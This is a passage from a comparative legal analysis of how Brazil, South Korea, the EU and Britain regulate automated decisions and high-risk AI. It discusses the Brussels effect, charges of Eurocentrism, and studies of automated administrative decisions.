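Brazil's AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, would combine the two approaches. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, which could amend it. Like the AI Act, the Senate's text bans some uses of AI and places heavier duties, including impact assessments, on high-risk systems.

Brazil's AI bill offers individuals more than the AI Act does. A person affected by a high-risk system could demand an explanation, contest the result and ask for human review. The first two rights cover recommendations and predictions as well as decisions, so a company could not avoid them by having an employee sign whatever the software proposed. The European rule on which Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law was modelled has never been this broad.

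The bill would also restore much of what President Bolsonaro vetoed in 2019, at least for high-risk systems. But the Senate qualified the right to human review so that it takes account of the context, the risk and the state of the technology. A company could use that qualification to revive the cost argument behind the veto.

The Senate chose to have the ANPD, the data protection authority, coordinate existing regulators, such as those for banking and telecommunications, rather than create a new AI regulator. This makes sense in a country where a bank supervisor already understands credit models, but the ANPD would take on the work before it had finished its rules on automated decisions under the older law. Until it finished them, the courts might again have to decide what a review means.

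### What South Korea took from the AI Act

South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026, almost two years before the comparable European duties are now due to apply. South Korea therefore has no European enforcement to learn from, and its companies and officials will be the first to find out how such duties work.

The Korean Act regulates "high-impact" AI, a category that resembles the European one and includes hiring and loan screening. Businesses that provide such systems must manage risks, keep documents, arrange for human supervision and prepare a way to explain results. The explanation should cover the main criteria behind a result and give an overview of the training data, as far as technically possible.

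The National Assembly left out Europe's list of banned uses and its large fines. The maximum fine is 30 million won, the same as for violating people's rights under Article 37-2 of the country's data protection law. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. The science ministry, which promotes the AI industry, also enforces the Act, so a company might reasonably expect it to be patient.

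A rejected job applicant would find it hard to use Korea's counterpart to the AI Act directly. The law states as a principle that people affected by AI should be able to get a meaningful explanation, but it gives them no procedure like the one in Article 37-2. An employer that buys interview software may also count as its user, in which case most of the duties stay with the seller. The seller knows how the model works but not why the employer rejected the applicant.

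The applicant therefore still depends on Article 37-2, with its exclusions for consent and contracts. The new Act could help indirectly, because the employer will find it harder to claim that it cannot explain the result if the seller has documented the main criteria.

### The Commission's plan to reword Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a second omnibus, on data rather than AI, that would amend the GDPR. Article 22 currently opens with a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The amended article would instead allow organisations to make such decisions, but only under the three existing exceptions.

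The new wording would fit the CJEU's view that the article applies even if nobody invokes it. But it would start from what companies may do instead of what people can refuse, which could influence judges in close cases.

The proposed change to the contract exception matters more to the driver. It would allow a decision to count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. At present she can argue that Uber did not need to let software close her account, because it had employees who could have investigated first. That argument would probably fail under the new wording. She could still ask for human intervention afterwards, but by then she would have stopped earning.

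Member states objected to the new structure. In March 2026 the digital rights network EDRi welcomed a draft from the Council, which represents the governments, because it appeared to remove the structural changes to the article (EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026)). A compromise text of 21 May from the Council of the EU (2026) restored the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* also reported that this right had returned in the preamble.

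The May text would restore the familiar wording, but its preamble still says that a company may automate a decision even if a human could also make it. The driver might therefore still lose the argument about necessity.

The omnibus could also affect how she gets her evidence. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might have tried to use this against a driver who requests her trip records to get her job back. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, points out that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers, and cites a European Trade Union Institute study that found the proposal would weaken employees' data protection. The Council of the EU would instead have let a company refuse if it could demonstrate an "abusive intention". That test is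 better for the driver, although companies could still argue about what she intended.

The talks then stalled over the summer, when the governments' representatives took the file off their agenda and left it to the Irish presidency, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations*. They agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin once Parliament has settled its own position, White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until the governments and Parliament agree on a final text, the 2016 version of Article 22 remains the law.

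### Britain has already replaced it

Britain kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. A company can now make most solely automated decisions without meeting one of Article 22's three exceptions, as long as it has an ordinary legal ground for using the data and provides safeguards. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data.

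The safeguards are similar to the European ones. The company must give the driver information about the decision, let her respond and contest it, and let her obtain human intervention. Britain has therefore moved towards Brazil's approach, which allows automated decisions and lets the person object afterwards, though Britain has kept the right to human intervention that Brazil removed.

The British Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". Kenya's regulations and Nigeria's Act refer to decisions without *any* human involvement, which lets a company avoid the rules by appointing a reviewer in name only. Both countries could borrow the British definition without adopting the rest of the reform. They would need to be careful about another British provision, which lets a minister make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. A minister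 could use that power to narrow the rule.

### What happens to the older copies

When Britain or the EU amends its rules, the laws that Kenya and Chile borrowed from them do not change. Kenya's section 35 still follows a British procedure from 2018 that supplemented the old Article 22. Chile's new law, due to apply from October 2027, contains the three exceptions and safeguards that Britain has just dropped or rearranged. Either country could soon have a stricter rule than the place it borrowed from.

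That may be good for the driver, but it creates two difficulties. First, if the EU adopts a new contract exception, the CJEU will later interpret words that other countries' laws do not contain. A Kenyan lawyer could still cite SCHUFA for the older text, but would have to explain why a newer European judgment should not apply. Lawyers in Serbia, whose statute mirrors the GDPR, would face the same problem.

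The second difficulty is political, because companies can argue that a country has no reason to keep a rule that its original author found too burdensome. Warning that the country could lose free data flows from the EU will be less persuasive than before, because the Commission renewed its adequacy decisions for Britain in December 2025, after the British Parliament had replaced Article 22. Japan and South Korea already had such decisions without a general rule on automated decisions, and Brazil obtained one in January 2026 with a weaker rule.

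A legislature that wants to keep the older protection should therefore record its own reasons for doing so. Brazilian judges can justify a driver's right to a hearing from Brazil's constitution, so a change in European law would barely affect their reasoning. A rule whose only stated purpose is to match the GDPR is easier to repeal when the GDPR changes.

### Whether the AI Act is spreading

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), the fullest early forecast, tentatively concluded that parts of the AI Act would spread through both companies and legislation, the two routes that the Brussels effect describes. It examined the Commission's original proposal, before the European Parliament added the right to an explanation.

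Siegmann and Anderljung thought companies are most likely to sell one EU-compliant product everywhere if complying affects the basic design of a system and multinationals dominate the market. They therefore expected European rules to spread abroad through medical devices and some worker management systems. They thought this was less likely for credit scoring and government systems, whose markets are more regional.

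If they are right, a ride-hailing driver in Nairobi may benefit from the AI Act without any Kenyan legislation, but someone refused a loan by a Kenyan app or a welfare card by an Indian state will not. Their summary names risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as the requirements most likely to spread abroad, but not human oversight. A company can ship the same software with an override button to every country, but it has to pay someone in each place to use the button.

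No one can properly test this part of the forecast yet because companies do not have to meet the high-risk duties until December 2027. The delay also gives them less reason to redesign products now.

Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast about legislation has been reasonably accurate. They expected countries with close trade ties to the EU to adopt similar rules. South Korea has passed a law with a comparable category of risky systems, and Brazil's Senate has approved a bill with one. But both legislatures changed the parts that matter most to individuals, and in opposite directions. Brazil's senators added rights that the AI Act lacks, while South Korea's legislators avoided large fines and bans. Measuring the EU's influence only by counting laws with a "high-risk" category would miss these differences.

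Siegmann and Anderljung were also right that the United States was unlikely to set a stricter standard. Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* describes how the Biden administration encouraged human review of important automated decisions by federal agencies, and how the Trump administration scaled this back in the name of efficiency. Siegmann and Anderljung expected China to borrow some rules but doubted that it would protect individuals against the state's own use of AI. This was too pessimistic about the text of China's data protection law, which formally binds state bodies, but it has so far been accurate about practice.

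They advised the EU to take special care over the design of its model because other countries might copy it, but in their summary they did not foresee how quickly the EU would revise it. South Korea's law was in force before the EU had settled when its own high-risk duties would start.

### The charge of Eurocentrism

Some critics object to exporting European rules even when the rules work. In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) argue that scholars of the Brussels effect mistake compliance for legitimacy. Meta earns about a quarter of its revenue in Europe and was fined €1.2 billion there in 2023. Mei and Broyde write that when Meta changes its systems to suit European law, it does so to avoid costs, not because it endorses European values. They add that presenting those values as universal repeats an old habit of treating Europe's traditions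 as everyone's.

Critics who say that imported rules lack democratic consent are right about companies. If Uber extended a European review procedure to Kenya, no Kenyan would have voted for it, and Uber could withdraw it at will. The argument is weaker for statutes. Brazil's Congress, South Korea's National Assembly and Karnataka's legislature all changed what they borrowed, and voters can remove the legislators. A government under pressure to win the European Commission's approval for data flows has less freedom than this suggests, but the Commission has approved laws that differ substantially from Article 22.

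Mei and Broyde want communities to have a say before a public body uses an algorithm on them, and individuals to be able to refuse it. Their proposal draws on early modern Protestant political thought and American constitutional law, so it is no more universal than the GDPR, though they offer it only for the United States. The idea of prior consent is still useful elsewhere. In Telangana, for example, the state did not ask families before it combined 30 databases to decide who could buy subsidised grain.

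Çapar (2022), in *Global regulatory competition on digital rights and data protection*, makes a narrower criticism of the EU and the United States. Both regulate data in ways that affect people abroad, but they tend not to take those people's interests into account, even though they have the resources to do so. Çapar calls this a more inward-looking form of Eurocentrism than the old expansionist kind. He recommends mutual recognition, in which legal systems accept each other's different rules, over harmonisation, in which they all adopt the same rules.

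The adequacy decisions for Brazil and South Korea already come fairly close to mutual recognition on this subject, since the Commission did not insist on a copy of Article 22. The omnibus is a better example of what worries Çapar. Chileans, Kenyans and Nigerians live under versions of the article but have no vote on changes to the EU's text. The EU cannot give them one, but it could at least examine how a change would affect countries that use the text and publish the findings.

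### The case for a common minimum

Supporters of export can point to lower costs. Siegmann and Anderljung note that similar laws reduce the extra burden on companies that serve both markets, and that governments may expect a European model to be well made. Copying a law also saves a small justice ministry months of drafting. But the ministry then has to keep up with the amendments, train officials and explain the law to companies. This work costs much more than drafting, and copying the text provides no money for it.

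They can also argue that countries already agree on the basics. A 2026 study of automated decisions by public authorities compared eleven legal systems: the EU, eight European countries, the United States and China. Researchers answered a common questionnaire and applied their own law to invented cases. In one, the authority's online platform refused someone a bonus with no explanation except that the person was not entitled to it. Ferrari Zumbini reports that nearly every system would treat this refusal as unlawful because the authority gave no reasons.

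The study found broad agreement that an authority must be open about its use of software, hear the people affected, give reasons, keep records of how the software reached a result, provide human supervision and let people challenge the outcome. Legal systems differ on when a human must be involved: before use, to design and test the software; during use, to monitor it; or afterwards, to check a result before it becomes final. Germany allows full automation only where a law permits it and an official would have had no discretion. Italy's 2025 AI law confines AI to a supporting role and keeps a person solely responsible for the decision.

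This agreement comes mostly from older principles about how the state must treat people, rather than from AI law. Most of the systems have neither a definition of automated administrative decisions nor a general law that authorises them (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026, *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions*). The Indian Supreme Court also applied older principles when it ordered Telangana to check the ration cards the state had cancelled. A country that already has a duty to give reasons may gain more by enforcing it than by importing a new rule.

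The evidence for a worldwide minimum is thin, though, since only two of the eleven systems are outside Europe. Ferrari Zumbini describes the rights against the state in one of those two, China, as "only theoretical" at present. The agreed principles bind public authorities, so they would not help the driver against a private app.

According to the study, the value of a right of appeal depends on five conditions. People must know that an algorithm was involved and be able to get the information they need. Judges must have technical competence, court procedures must be able to handle technical evidence and trade secrets, and a suitable remedy must be available. A country cannot import most of these conditions by copying a statute.

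A related study raises doubts about how much the choice of statute affects governments. *Automating Administrative Decisions in Europe and the United States* (Conticelli, Ferrari Zumbini and Infantino, 2025) compared 20 European legal systems with the United States. It found large differences in how countries regulate automated decisions and in how far public authorities use them, but no apparent correlation between the two.

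These findings give little support to governments that avoid oversight rules for fear of slowing down their digital services, or to campaigners who expect a strict law to keep software out of welfare offices. The study measured how much governments automate, not how they treat people when they do, so Telangana would count as a heavy user of automation regardless of how it had treated Bismillah Bee.
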